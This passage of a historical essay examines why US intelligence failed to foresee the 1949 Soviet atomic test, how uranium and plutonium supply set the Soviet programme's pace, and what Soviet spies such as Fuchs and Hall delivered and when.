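The calcium records also contained a clue to when the first Soviet reactor started. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity requirements based on theoretical figures for how strongly each impurity absorbs neutrons. In February 1947 they replaced them with much more practical ones. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues thought Soviet physicists had learned more from a partial model of a reactor, about a tenth of full size, but the physicists had been running a complete reactor since Christmas 1946. The records could not have proved this, but the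 analysts could have treated it as a real possibility, which would have moved their worst case to about August 1949.

### Graphite, heavy water and a finished chemical plant

The July 1949 estimate had a similar difficulty with the reactor's moderator, which could be either graphite or heavy water. In a cover note for the State Department, R. Gordon Arneson wrote that intelligence now had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. There were "not even low grade rumors" about graphite of the necessary purity. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

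The Soviets had chosen graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* cites a Russian account in which Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, told Stalin in 1946 that they had done so to save time. The committee kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because it did not rule out a graphite reactor. But it had no estimate of Soviet graphite production, so it based its detailed calculation on heavy water, which played no part in the first bomb.

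The calcium could have helped here too, because a graphite reactor needs purer uranium than a heavy-water reactor, and the Soviet specifications were strict enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt later found it odd that nobody had concluded the Soviets were planning a graphite reactor. He suggested that because the Americans used very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor, they assumed the Soviets might do the same.

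Arneson also mentioned evidence that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant, apparently for extracting plutonium. He suggested that either the Americans had misread the evidence or the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the United States had done during the war. He did not raise the possibility that the Soviets already had plutonium to process. The test came eight weeks after the date of the estimate.

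British and American officers trusted the Bitterfeld information enough to plan sabotage based on it. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran the British side of atomic intelligence, proposed spoiling the calcium with boron. An American colleague suggested a rare form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well and would be harder to detect in a routine chemical check. The Americans supplied the material, but then the plant stopped distilling calcium for about a year. This meant a larger dose was needed, which Welsh's agent refused to add. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues took the stoppage to mean that the Soviets had started their own distillation plant, another sign that the programme was moving ahead. Lowenhaupt still believed this explanation in 1973.

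### Why the evidence did not change the date

On 29 September 1949, within a week of the public announcement of the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant that estimates of Soviet uranium had relied entirely on geological reasoning from old surveys. Steury, drawing on the anthropologist Charles Ziegler's study of the atomic estimates, shows how the surveys misled the analysts. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but Western intelligence had no direct evidence that these existed. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later suggested that Soviet deception had made the analysts confident in their ore figures. Steury rejects this because he thinks the prewar surveys are enough to explain that confidence.

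Steury also suggests, among other reasons, that the analysts came from the sciences, where hard data counted most, and may not have been used to working with softer information from secret sources. This explanation fits Bitterfeld badly because the evidence from there was harder than the ore figures. It included monthly weights, shipping papers and laboratory analyses, while the ore figures were extrapolations. The analysts may have trusted the geology more because it looked like science.

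His point about attention is more convincing. The Office of Reports and Estimates produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the Italian election seemed more urgent. The office also did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project, and held this view until at least July 1950.

Many officials also misjudged when the Soviets had begun. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The report attributed the astonishment of 1949 to a general belief that Soviet atomic work had started only after the war, when it had in fact gone on through most of the war. The analysts who reconstructed the Soviet program from the calcium orders partly shared this belief. They thought the Soviets had no coordinated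 plan in August 1945, but Stalin's government set up its Special Committee that month.

Houghton (2013) argues in his dissertation, *The Principal Uncertainty*, that the failure was much wider, extending to how the Americans collected intelligence, analysed it and got it to the people who needed it. They had done all three well against Germany, and by late 1944 Groves's officers had established that there would be no German bomb. After the war the government broke up most of this wartime intelligence organisation and did not carry out a proposal for a permanent, worldwide version of the scientific mission to Germany. A dispute over who should have Groves's remaining staff lasted from August 1946 until early 1947. After the CIA got them, the Atomic Energy Commission still set up its own intelligence division and did not share what it learned, even when the CIA asked.

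Houghton also describes how the error reinforced itself. American leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, to build a good intelligence system. The weak system that resulted produced estimates that a Soviet bomb was still far off, which made it seem safe to keep waiting.

Houghton is right that collection inside the Soviet Union was poor, and his claim that many estimates used no information from there is fair, since the best sources were in Germany. But the calcium case is evidence that collection was not the main problem. By 1948, according to Lowenhaupt, British and American officers knew as much about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Soviets did. They collected the information, checked it and sent it to the right analysts, who reported it accurately and then discounted it. More agents might have produced more evidence of the same kind, which the analysts could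 also have discounted.

### How the United States learned of the test

The Air Force detected the test that the analysts had missed, using a method that did not depend on forecasts. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had asked what the government was doing to detect Soviet tests. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* quotes his view that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere would "perhaps be the only means" of detecting one. General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the task to the Army Air Forces that September. An interim system was in routine operation by the spring of 1949, only a few months before the Soviet test.

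On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, an American weather aircraft flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust. Technicians there checked the filters with a Geiger counter and found radioactivity. This was the 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so there was good reason to doubt this one until other evidence supported it.

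Over the next two weeks that evidence came from several sources. The Air Force sent up more aircraft to collect samples, and Tracerlab, a private company, analysed the dust. Los Alamos analysed some of the dust separately and found fission products that were probably no more than a month old. After a warning from Washington, the British sent special flights to sample the same air as it passed north of Scotland, which they might have missed if they had waited for their next routine flight on 14 September. The Navy found traces in rainwater it had secretly collected in Alaska and Washington, D.C. Weather analysts tracked the air back to its source and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August.

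On 9 September, while much of this work was still under way, Hillenkoetter sent Truman a memorandum describing "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific (Burr, 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*). He was uncertain of the cause, but his first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. By 19 September the Air Force's specialists had concluded that the source was a plutonium bomb. A panel that included Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, reviewed their findings and agreed the next day. On 22 September General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Secretary of Defense that he believed the Soviets had set off a bomb.

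Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he cited evidence of "an atomic explosion" but did not say outright that the Soviets had a bomb. He added that his government had always taken into account the probability that other nations would develop atomic energy. It had, but it had not anticipated when the Soviets would do so. The announcement probably stunned Stalin, who had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own weapons work. In reply, the Soviets did not confirm the test and tried to give the impression that they had possessed the bomb since 1947.

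On 20 September, three days before the announcement, the Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Its director had told the president about the radioactivity eleven days earlier. Burr blames the office's distance from scientific intelligence work. The CIA issued a corrected version, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), on 25 October. The analysts inferred from the explosion that the Soviets must have had at least one plutonium reactor running since about October 1948. They contrasted the test with their July estimate of mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, but did not mention that they had considered mid-1953 most probable.

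## What set the pace in the Soviet Union: uranium, reactors and Soviet science

The CIA's analysts had to reconstruct the Soviet programme from airborne dust and shipping papers. Since the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian archivists and veterans of the project have published most of the dates and quantities that the analysts lacked. Shamberg (2001) brought many of these together in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, written for the US Air Force Academy. He had been an economist in the Soviet Union and had worked with one of the project's former managers. According to his dates, a shortage of uranium held the project back until late 1946, and after that making plutonium was the slowest part. The designers also ran late, but they finished the bomb's design before they had plutonium to put in the bomb.

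### Soviet physics before the war

Many of the project's leading scientists came from one Leningrad institute, directed by the physicist Abram Ioffe. Igor Kurchatov took over its nuclear department in 1933, when he was about 30, and ran a weekly seminar on the atomic nucleus from 1936 until the German invasion. The Radium Institute in the same city built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments.

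In 1939 and 1940 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton published calculations of the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. Shamberg believes these were the first such calculations published anywhere. The two men explained how heavy water or carbon could slow the neutrons and showed that a slight increase in the share of uranium-235 would make a continuous reaction possible. They also estimated the power of a nuclear explosion and presented their results at Ioffe's institute in the summer of 1939.

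In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron striking it. Spontaneous fission in plutonium-240 releases the stray neutrons that rule out a gun-type plutonium bomb.

The physics was good, but the Soviet Union did not yet have a weapons programme. In July 1940 three senior scientists asked the government to stockpile uranium and develop ways to separate its isotopes. Three researchers in Kharkov applied to patent a uranium bomb that year, although Khariton later judged that their design had nothing to do with a real one. Most Soviet physicists thought practical uses of atomic energy were at least 15 to 20 years away. A. M. Petrosyants, who later headed the Soviet atomic energy committee, claimed in 1995 that the army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years if Germany had not invaded. Shamberg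 rejects this, and he is surely right, because the country had neither a uranium industry nor a government that wanted a bomb.

American forecasters could have learned more about these scientists than they did. From the mid-1930s Soviet physicists published mostly in Soviet journals, few of which were translated, and Shamberg presumes that Western physicists knew little of their later work. There were few of them. Chernyshev (2025), a scientist at the weapons laboratory that built the first Soviet bomb, counts about 340 physicists in the country's main physics institutes at the end of 1945, of whom about 140 worked on nuclear problems. Just over 100 people worked in radiochemistry, the field needed to extract plutonium. New university faculties began to train more, but the first bomb depended largely on people who had entered the field before the war.

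### A small start in 1943

Stalin ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, after reports from Soviet spies about British work. In February 1943 the government set up an atomic project, and Kurchatov became its scientific director on Ioffe's recommendation. He made his most important technical decision in a handwritten note of 22 March 1943, when he proposed making a new element, plutonium, in a "uranium boiler", or reactor, and using it in a bomb. The project also pursued enriched uranium, but from then on the date of the first bomb depended mainly on reactors and the uranium to fuel them.

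Kurchatov had few people and little uranium. His laboratory in Moscow employed 74 people in April 1944, including 25 scientists. The government had ordered mining to begin at Taboshar in Central Asia, with a target of four tons of uranium salts a year. Kurchatov's first reactor eventually held 45 tons of uranium, which would have taken more than eleven years to produce at that rate. In April 1945 the mines still employed only 565 people, and donkeys and camels carried some of the ore down mountain paths.

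Chernyshev concludes that a decision to speed up the project before August 1945 would hardly have brought the bomb forward, because there was no uranium. His argument is convincing with regard to running a reactor, but the shortage resulted partly from the low priority Stalin had given the project. An earlier decision could have sent more geologists and miners to Central Asia and started the design of a production reactor, which did not begin until March 1946. The richer sources in Germany and Czechoslovakia, however, were out of Soviet reach until the last months of the war.

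### Where the uranium came from

Kurchatov wanted about 50 tons of exceptionally pure uranium metal for his first reactor, F-1. In December 1944 a Moscow institute delivered the first ingot, which weighed just over a kilogram. Most of the uranium for the reactor came from Germany. In May 1945 Avraami Zavenyagin, one of Beria's deputies, led a team of specialists there, including Khariton. They found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had brought from occupied Belgium. The uranium reached the Soviet Union at the end of the year, and the plant at Elektrostal made it into metal.

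Nikolaus Riehl, the German uranium specialist, helped to develop the process and organise production there, and the Soviet government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour. Soviet specialists later boasted that they had solved the problem of uranium metal in six months, from June to November 1946, whereas the Americans had needed 23. The comparison overstates the Soviet achievement, because the Soviets already had a laboratory method in 1944 and could draw on Riehl's experience.

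F-1 also needed about 400 tons of very pure graphite as a moderator. The Moscow Electrode Plant had to replace all its equipment to make the graphite, but had started production by August 1945, months before the German uranium arrived. Kurchatov started the reactor on 25 December 1946.

Kurchatov estimated that the German uranium saved about a year. The output of the mines makes this plausible, although a year may be too long for F-1 alone. Mines in Eastern Europe supplied 60.3 tons of uranium during 1946, more than the reactor held, but the ore arrived throughout the year and the plants still had to purify it and turn it into metal. Without the German stock, Kurchatov probably could not have loaded F-1 until some time in 1947. The production reactor needed even more fuel, so the delay could have grown to a year by the time that reactor was ready.

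From 1947 the Soviet Union had a real uranium industry, and most of its uranium came from mines abroad, in Saxony (in the Soviet zone of Germany), Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. The figures below are in tons of uranium, and Shamberg takes them from Russian histories of the industry.

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe, including Saxony | Total | Share from Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
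| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 | 76% |
| 1948 | 135.7 | 446.9 | 582.6 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200.3 | 978.5 | 1,178.8 | 83% |

If half of the 1949 output came in the first six months, the mines supplied about 1,500 tons from the start of 1946 to mid-1949. American analysts had put the probable figure at 850. They were right that the Central Asian ore was poor, and in places it was even poorer than they believed. In 1947 the plants there processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium, about 370 grams per ton. The Soviets compensated by mining more of it, and by the beginning of 1950 the Central Asian enterprise employed over 18,000 people.

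Its first director, a security-police colonel named B. N. Chirkov, described in a memoir how Stalin had explained the job to him. By Chirkov's account, Stalin thought the Americans would need about five years to build enough bombs to dictate terms, and Kurchatov had assured the Soviet leadership that he could have a bomb by then if he had uranium. A memoir is weak evidence for the exact words of a private talk, but Kurchatov's condition agrees with everything else known about the project in 1945.

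### From the first reactor to the first core

The table divides the four years of full effort into the steps that led to the test.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort begins | 20 August 1945 | |
| F-1 starts | 25 December 1946 | 16 |
| Production reactor reaches full power | 22 June 1948 | 18 |
| First plutonium leaves the separation plant | 26 February 1949 | 8 |
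| Plutonium core finished | Early August 1949 | 5 |
| RDS-1 test | 29 August 1949 | 1 |

An institute under Nikolai Dollezhal began designing the production reactor, called A, nine months before F-1 started. In September 1946 the government decided to build a complete plutonium works around it at Chelyabinsk-40, a closed town in the Urals. Experiments with F-1 then helped the engineers settle the production reactor's size and operating conditions. It is hard to tell how much of the 18 months after F-1 was spent waiting for fuel and how much on construction, because the two overlapped.

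About 45,000 people worked on the construction in 1947 and 1948, most of them prisoners. Beria could supply them because he controlled the labour camps as well as the atomic project. Prisoners mostly did the plain physical work that Groves had conceded they could do, along with some of the most dangerous jobs, while engineers and scientists did the technical work. Another 7,000 prisoners worked at a uranium enrichment plant, also in the Urals, at first with almost no machinery. A prisoner there who exceeded his daily quota by enough had three days taken off his sentence.

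The financial cost is harder to establish. On 21 June 1946 the Soviet Council of Ministers set out the programme for the bomb laboratory in a resolution, *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons*, and allotted 30 million roubles for the laboratory's first buildings. But it let the builders start without an approved design or a cost estimate and charge for whatever they spent. This suited leaders who cared far more about time than money, but it makes it difficult to work out a total to compare with the cost of the Manhattan Project.

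Reactor A reached its planned power of 100 megawatts in June 1948, but it broke down repeatedly. In January 1949 the operators had to shut it down for major repairs, and they restarted it only at the end of March. The Soviet Union had no second production reactor until 1950. The Americans had started three by early 1945, according to Chernyshev, so a long stoppage at one of them would not have halted their supply.

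The Soviets went from their first reactor to a production reactor somewhat faster than the Americans, who took nearly two years. The Soviets then lost this advantage because they took 14 months to get from the production reactor to a bomb test, which the Americans did in less than a year.

Extracting the plutonium was a large chemical operation. Vitaly Khlopin's Radium Institute developed the process, and the separation plant opened at the end of 1948, about six months after the reactor reached full power. Plutonium made up only about 0.01 per cent of the uranium that came out of the reactor, so workers had to dissolve about 50 tons of highly radioactive uranium to obtain five kilograms, the amount Shamberg says a Soviet bomb typically needed. Each ton of uranium required more than 11 tons of nitric acid.

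The first piece of plutonium metal, weighing 8.7 grams, went to Kurchatov's laboratory on 14 April 1949. The plant finished the two halves of the bomb's core at the beginning of August. The reactor's shutdown probably delayed the core, though by less time than the shutdown lasted, because the chemists could still process fuel that had already come out. Production remained slow after the test. By Chernyshev's figures, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949, and the United States had produced about 950.

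### The missed deadlines

The Soviet government had expected its bomb much sooner. In April 1946 the Soviet Council of Ministers founded a bomb laboratory, Design Bureau No. 11 (KB-11), in the town of Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow. Khariton was its chief designer. The resolution of June 1946, which disguised the bomb as a "jet engine", gave KB-11 until 1 January 1948 to ready a plutonium bomb for a test on the ground and until 1 March 1948 for a test from an aircraft. A uranium gun bomb was to follow by 1 June 1948.

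RDS-1 missed the January 1948 deadline by 20 months. In February 1948, the government admitted that KB-11 had not finished the bomb's main components on time, and blamed the novelty of the work and unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. It set a new deadline of 1 March 1949, which the project missed by six months.

The admission makes it sound as if the designers were responsible for the delay. They were certainly late. The 1946 plan had called for the design of the main components by July 1947, and KB-11 did not solve the last design problems until January 1949. But a test requires both a finished bomb mechanism and a plutonium core, so it has to wait for whichever comes later:

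earliest possible test = later of (mechanism ready, core ready)

The plutonium core was ready about seven months after the design, so a faster design would not by itself have produced an earlier test. The real margin was smaller, because KB-11 was testing the bomb's parts from January to August. Even so, the 1949 test had to wait for plutonium, which matters for judging how much time the stolen American design could have saved.

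The January 1948 deadline was never realistic for plutonium. The government did not decide to build the works at Chelyabinsk-40 until three months after setting the deadline, and the reactor then took 21 months to reach full power. Even if the reactor and separation plant had been ready on time, the designers would still have caused a delay of about a year.

These deadlines would have been valuable to American intelligence, but not as forecasts. An American spy who copied the resolution in June 1946 could have told Washington that the Soviets were building a plutonium bomb and planned to have it within 18 months. An analyst who relied on that date would have predicted the bomb 20 months too early. The revised deadline, set in February 1948, was only six months early, much closer than the CIA's most probable date of mid-1953. Analysts could have best used such a document to learn the order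 of the steps, and then looked for evidence of how far each had got.

### Enriched uranium and the German specialists

The uranium route took longer, although builders started on a gaseous diffusion plant in the Urals in December 1945. The plant ran its first stages in 1948, but machines broke down and the uranium gas decomposed inside them. It could enrich uranium only to 75 per cent uranium-235, while the weapons scientists wanted 94 per cent, so the project had to finish the enrichment in a second plant with a 6,000-ton electromagnet. Rafferty had estimated that a diffusion plant would take ten years or more without American know-how. The Soviets had one working, badly, in about three, although they had read the Smyth Report and received intelligence reports on the method.

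Beria visited the plant during these troubles and gave its managers three months to fix them. He advised them to "prepare rusks", the dry bread that Russians took to prison. He also arranged for leading chemists to examine the plant, and their proposals led to new motors, replacement machinery and a supply of dry air. Fear no doubt made people work hard, but solving this problem took outside expertise.

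Most of the German scientists in the Soviet Union worked on enrichment, so they had little influence on the date of the first bomb. About 200 specialists came at first, including 33 with doctorates, and by the end of 1948 there were about 300 Germans, counting skilled workers. The physicists Manfred von Ardenne and Gustav Hertz each ran an institute near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where staff studied ways to separate isotopes. When the diffusion plant was in trouble, its scientific head, Isaak Kikoin, asked some of the Germans for advice. After a couple of days at the plant, they said its scale astonished them and they could not help.

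The Soviet authorities kept the Germans away from the design and construction of the bomb itself. Riehl's work at Elektrostal mattered more to the timetable than that of the Sukhumi institutes, because F-1 could not start without uranium metal. But there is no good estimate of how long Soviet chemists would have needed to produce the metal in quantity without him.

### Why the first bomb was a copy

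After 1991, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that spies deserved the main credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov rejected this claim in *The Khariton version* (1993) and gave the main credit to Soviet physicists. Yet Khariton had already acknowledged in a 1992 newspaper interview that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one. His admission is more credible because, as the Soviet bomb's chief designer, he had good reason to play this down.

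Khariton and Smirnov, in a passage that Shamberg quotes, write that the project received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in the second half of 1945. The scientists had to do extensive calculations and experiments to establish that it was genuine. They then chose the American design because it had already worked. Khariton and Smirnov write that any other choice would have been "intolerable and simply flippant", because relations with the United States were tense and the scientists were responsible for the success of the first test.

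The scientists also had personal reasons to avoid risks. Veterans of the project said that Beria kept a list of the people involved and the honours each would get if the bomb worked. If it failed, the leading group could expect execution and the next group 25 years in prison. The veterans based this account on conversations they said they had overheard, but the threat was plausible coming from Beria. Shamberg adds that neither Stalin nor his aides fully trusted Soviet scientists to produce their own design.

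KB-11 copied the bomb's design but still had to do the work of making it. Only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew where the design had come from. The rest received general instructions and had to justify each component with their own calculations and tests, and many learned of the design's origin only in the 1990s. Soviet factories also had to produce every part. The finished weapon weighed 4.7 tons and was 1.5 metres in diameter, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*.

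Meanwhile, the designers began experiments on a better design in the spring of 1948, although Khariton and Smirnov say that the decision to copy the American bomb slowed this work. By 1949 Zeldovich and three colleagues had set out calculations and experimental results supporting the new design. The Soviet Union tested it in September 1951 as RDS-2, a name used in 1946 for the planned uranium gun bomb. The new bomb weighed a little over half as much as RDS-1 and had a yield equivalent to about 38,000 tons of TNT, compared with 22,000 for RDS-1. Accounts differ on whether its core was plutonium or enriched uranium.

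RDS-2 is strong evidence that Soviet scientists understood implosion well enough to improve on the American design. It is weaker evidence of how soon they could have built a first bomb unaided, because by 1951 they had already built and tested a copy of the American bomb. Pursuing only their own design would have let them concentrate on it sooner, but they would have had no proven weapon to learn from and would still have had to wait for the same plutonium.

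## What Soviet spies delivered, and when

The American design that KB-11 copied reached Moscow in October 1945, after four years of Soviet spying on the British and American projects. By then Soviet agents had reported that a bomb was feasible, that a reactor could make the material for one, and that implosion could set it off. Some of these reports changed the Soviet project's next steps, while others went unused for a long time after they reached Moscow.

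### The MAUD report

British scientists finished the MAUD report in July 1941. According to Ord, a summary reached Moscow in September. In Washington, Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The Soviets therefore had the summary at about the same time as the American physicists, perhaps slightly earlier.

The source was probably John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge Five, a group of Soviet agents in Britain. He was private secretary to a minister with access to secret files. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Cairncross denied being the source in 1993. Donald Maclean, another of the five, also reported on the British work at about the same time, so the date of the leak is more certain than the identity of the spy.

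Stalin did not order uranium research to resume until September 1942, a year after the MAUD summary arrived. The German invasion accounts for much of the delay. In early 1942 agents also reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, and in April Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin because Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Because these other warnings came in before Stalin gave the order, nobody can say how much the MAUD summary influenced him. The summary also dealt mainly with a uranium-235 bomb, while the first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

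### Reactors and plutonium

Two facts that reached Moscow in March 1943 had a much clearer effect. Ord thinks both may have come from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis and joined the British project in May 1941. Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence later that year.

Soviet spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium. In 1940, Soviet physicists had calculated that a reactor with an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the only arrangement they had considered, would need enriched uranium. A reactor therefore seemed to require the same isotope separation as a uranium bomb. Once they learned that the British and Americans were working with natural uranium, they knew the problem had a solution, looked for another arrangement, and found the lattice almost immediately.

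The other fact was that a reactor would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. American scientists had worked this out in theory in May 1940 and isolated plutonium in early 1941. This information changed the Soviet project more than anything else the spies delivered, because it led to Kurchatov's note of 22 March and then to the plutonium route that produced the first Soviet bomb.

### Implosion

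The plutonium bomb also depended on implosion, which Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, had proposed in April 1943. The laboratory made it a main task in the summer of 1944, after finding that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fail.

Ord writes that news of implosion reached Moscow in March 1945 but doesn't name the source. It may have been Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos. In a separate list of spies, Ord writes that Hall gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb in October 1944, while OSTI dates Hall's first contact with Soviet intelligence to November. If Hall was the source, the Soviets may have had his report for months before it reached a scientist who could judge it.

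In March 1945 the Soviets had no reactor and no plutonium, so they had no immediate use for implosion. But they could plan for it from the start, whereas the Americans had first worked on a plutonium gun and had to give it up. Ord suggests that the Americans might have abandoned plutonium altogether if they had discovered the problem with the gun earlier. The Soviets were less likely to make that mistake because they heard of a possible solution before they had built a reactor.

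### The design of the bomb

Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British mission, a group of scientists Britain had sent to help the American project. Soviet intelligence had lost contact with him early that year and had to find him again. He later reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945, though the test took place on 16 July. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on a book by the historian David Holloway, credits him with supplying the key information on implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions.

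In September 1945 Fuchs met Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a Soviet courier, and told him how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb in October. The Americans had tested that design only three months earlier.

Fuchs was more valuable to the Soviets than the other spies at Los Alamos because he knew much more. According to *Oscar Seborer* (Carr 2020), a study by a Los Alamos historian, he was a senior theoretical physicist who could attend technical meetings across the laboratory, and he knew something about the work of every major part of it. He had also helped design the control system of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Few senior researchers knew as much about both making bomb material and designing the weapon.

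David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on details of the shapes of the explosive charges, how the laboratory cast them, and the initiator, the small device at the centre of the bomb that releases neutrons at the right moment. Pruitt, writing for the History Channel's website, dates Greenglass's hand-drawn sketch to mid-1945, while Ord dates his information to September. George Koval, an American whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in the Soviet Union, worked as a radiation officer at Oak Ridge and also passed on details of the initiator, probably in 1945. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, delivered documents and samples of two uranium isotopes.

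The smaller deliveries from Hall and Greenglass helped the Soviets check what Fuchs had told them. Hall's information was less detailed than Fuchs's but partly overlapped with it. OSTI notes that the three men did not know of one another's spying, so Soviet scientists had more reason to believe their reports when they agreed. The published Smyth Report could not be used to check the information on implosion because it omitted the subject.

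### "Perseus" and Oscar Seborer

Older lists of atomic spies, including Ord's, have an entry for "Perseus", an unidentified physicist. Ord credits him with passing 237 summaries of secret research papers to the Soviets in the spring of 1943. Former KGB officers promoted the story of Perseus in the early 1990s, and some researchers spent years trying to identify him.

Historians now generally think that Perseus never existed. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, conclude that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and not yet publicly exposed, and gave him traits that did not fit Hall to mislead the search. The story lost most of its support in 1995, when the US government released Venona, its collection of decrypted Soviet intelligence cables, which pointed to Hall. The cables do contain a similar code name, PERS, but historians have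 since matched it to Russell McNutt, a civil engineer at Kellex, the company that designed the gaseous diffusion plant.

The theft of the 237 summaries may be real even if Perseus was invented. OSTI describes several sources, known by code names, who passed on atomic research in 1943, and one or more of them could have supplied the papers.

In 2019 Klehr and Haynes identified another spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, from FBI files. Seborer, an Army technician trained in electrical engineering, worked at the laboratory from December 1944 until 1946. He left the United States in 1951 and settled in Moscow. The main evidence against him comes from Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company in New York, who had acted as a go-between for Seborer and a Soviet contact. In 1955 Needleman told a fellow communist, who was an FBI informant, that Seborer had "handed over to them the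 formula for the 'A' bomb".

Needleman was well placed to know that Seborer was a spy, but he was a lawyer, and his remark about a "formula" is poor evidence of what Seborer stole. Carr finds no record of it. He infers from Seborer's postings that Seborer could have known about the circuit that fired all the bomb's detonators at the same instant, and about some methods of measuring a test. Carr rejects a claim in the New York Times that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies, and compares his value to Greenglass's.

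The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* quotes Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian of the Cold War, who thinks espionage helped Soviet scientists more than they were willing to admit because it kept them from following false leads. The reactor news of 1943 is better evidence for this than the Seborer case, since nobody knows which false leads, if any, Seborer's information ruled out.

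### How fast the secrets leaked

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American projects roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The lags depend on what counts as the breakthrough, so the table gives two starting dates for any idea that came well before proof that it worked or a serious effort to use it.

| What leaked | When the British or Americans had it | When Moscow had it | Lag | What changed |
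|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb is feasible (MAUD report) | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months | Added to the case for resuming research in 1942 |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | Lattice proposed July 1939; first reactor December 1942 | March 1943 | 44 months or 3 months | Soviet physicists found the lattice |
| Reactors make plutonium for bombs | Theory May 1940; plutonium isolated early 1941 | March 1943 | 34 months or about 2 years | Kurchatov proposed the plutonium route |
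| Implosion | Proposed April 1943; main task from summer 1944 | March 1945 or some months earlier | At most 23 months or about 8 months | The Soviets could plan for implosion from the start |
| Detailed bomb design | Tested July 1945 | October 1945 | 3 months | Khariton copied the design |

The lags fall within Ord's range if they are counted from when the leader had shown that something worked or had committed to it. If they are counted from the first idea, the longest is almost four years. The later starting date is usually better for estimating a lead, because a rival gains most from learning which of many ideas is worth pursuing.

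The range also covers only secrets that leaked. The table would omit any process the Soviets never stole, however important, so the range cannot be used to estimate the chance that a particular secret will leak. The omission is probably not serious here, since OSTI judges that few aspects of the Manhattan Project stayed secret from the Soviet Union for long. Ord expects important ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate, even from developers with security as tight as Los Alamos's.

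The lags did not steadily shorten as the Soviets gained experience. The British report of 1941 reached Moscow in two months because the Soviets already had agents in the British government. News of plutonium took much longer to arrive, even though the Americans had discovered it earlier. So an analyst estimating how fast a secret will leak should ask whether the rival already has someone close to it.

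### How Moscow used the material

Beria distrusted much of what his spies sent him. Carnegie Quarterly quotes a KGB officer as saying that Beria suspected disinformation from the beginning and thought the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future. His fear had some basis. During the war the Soviets openly asked the United States for a kilogram of purified uranium, and the Americans sent uranium that they had deliberately left impure.

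Because of this distrust, the Soviet leaders saw no need to hurry their own programme, even though by July 1945 they had good information about the Manhattan Project, including the planned test. They gave the programme full support only after Hiroshima. For most of the war, the spies did more to guide Soviet scientists than to persuade the government.

Almost all the technical material went to Kurchatov. He wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, an official who oversaw the project, that the material let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". To hide the source from most of them, he proposed promising lines of research and made suggestions at seminars, and his colleagues then did the experiments themselves.

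This protected the spies, but it made Kurchatov alone responsible for judging the documents. In 1944 he noted that the latest batch he had reviewed ran to about 3,000 pages. A postwar Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000. He had to decide which pages were right and which of his colleagues could use them, while also running the laboratory.

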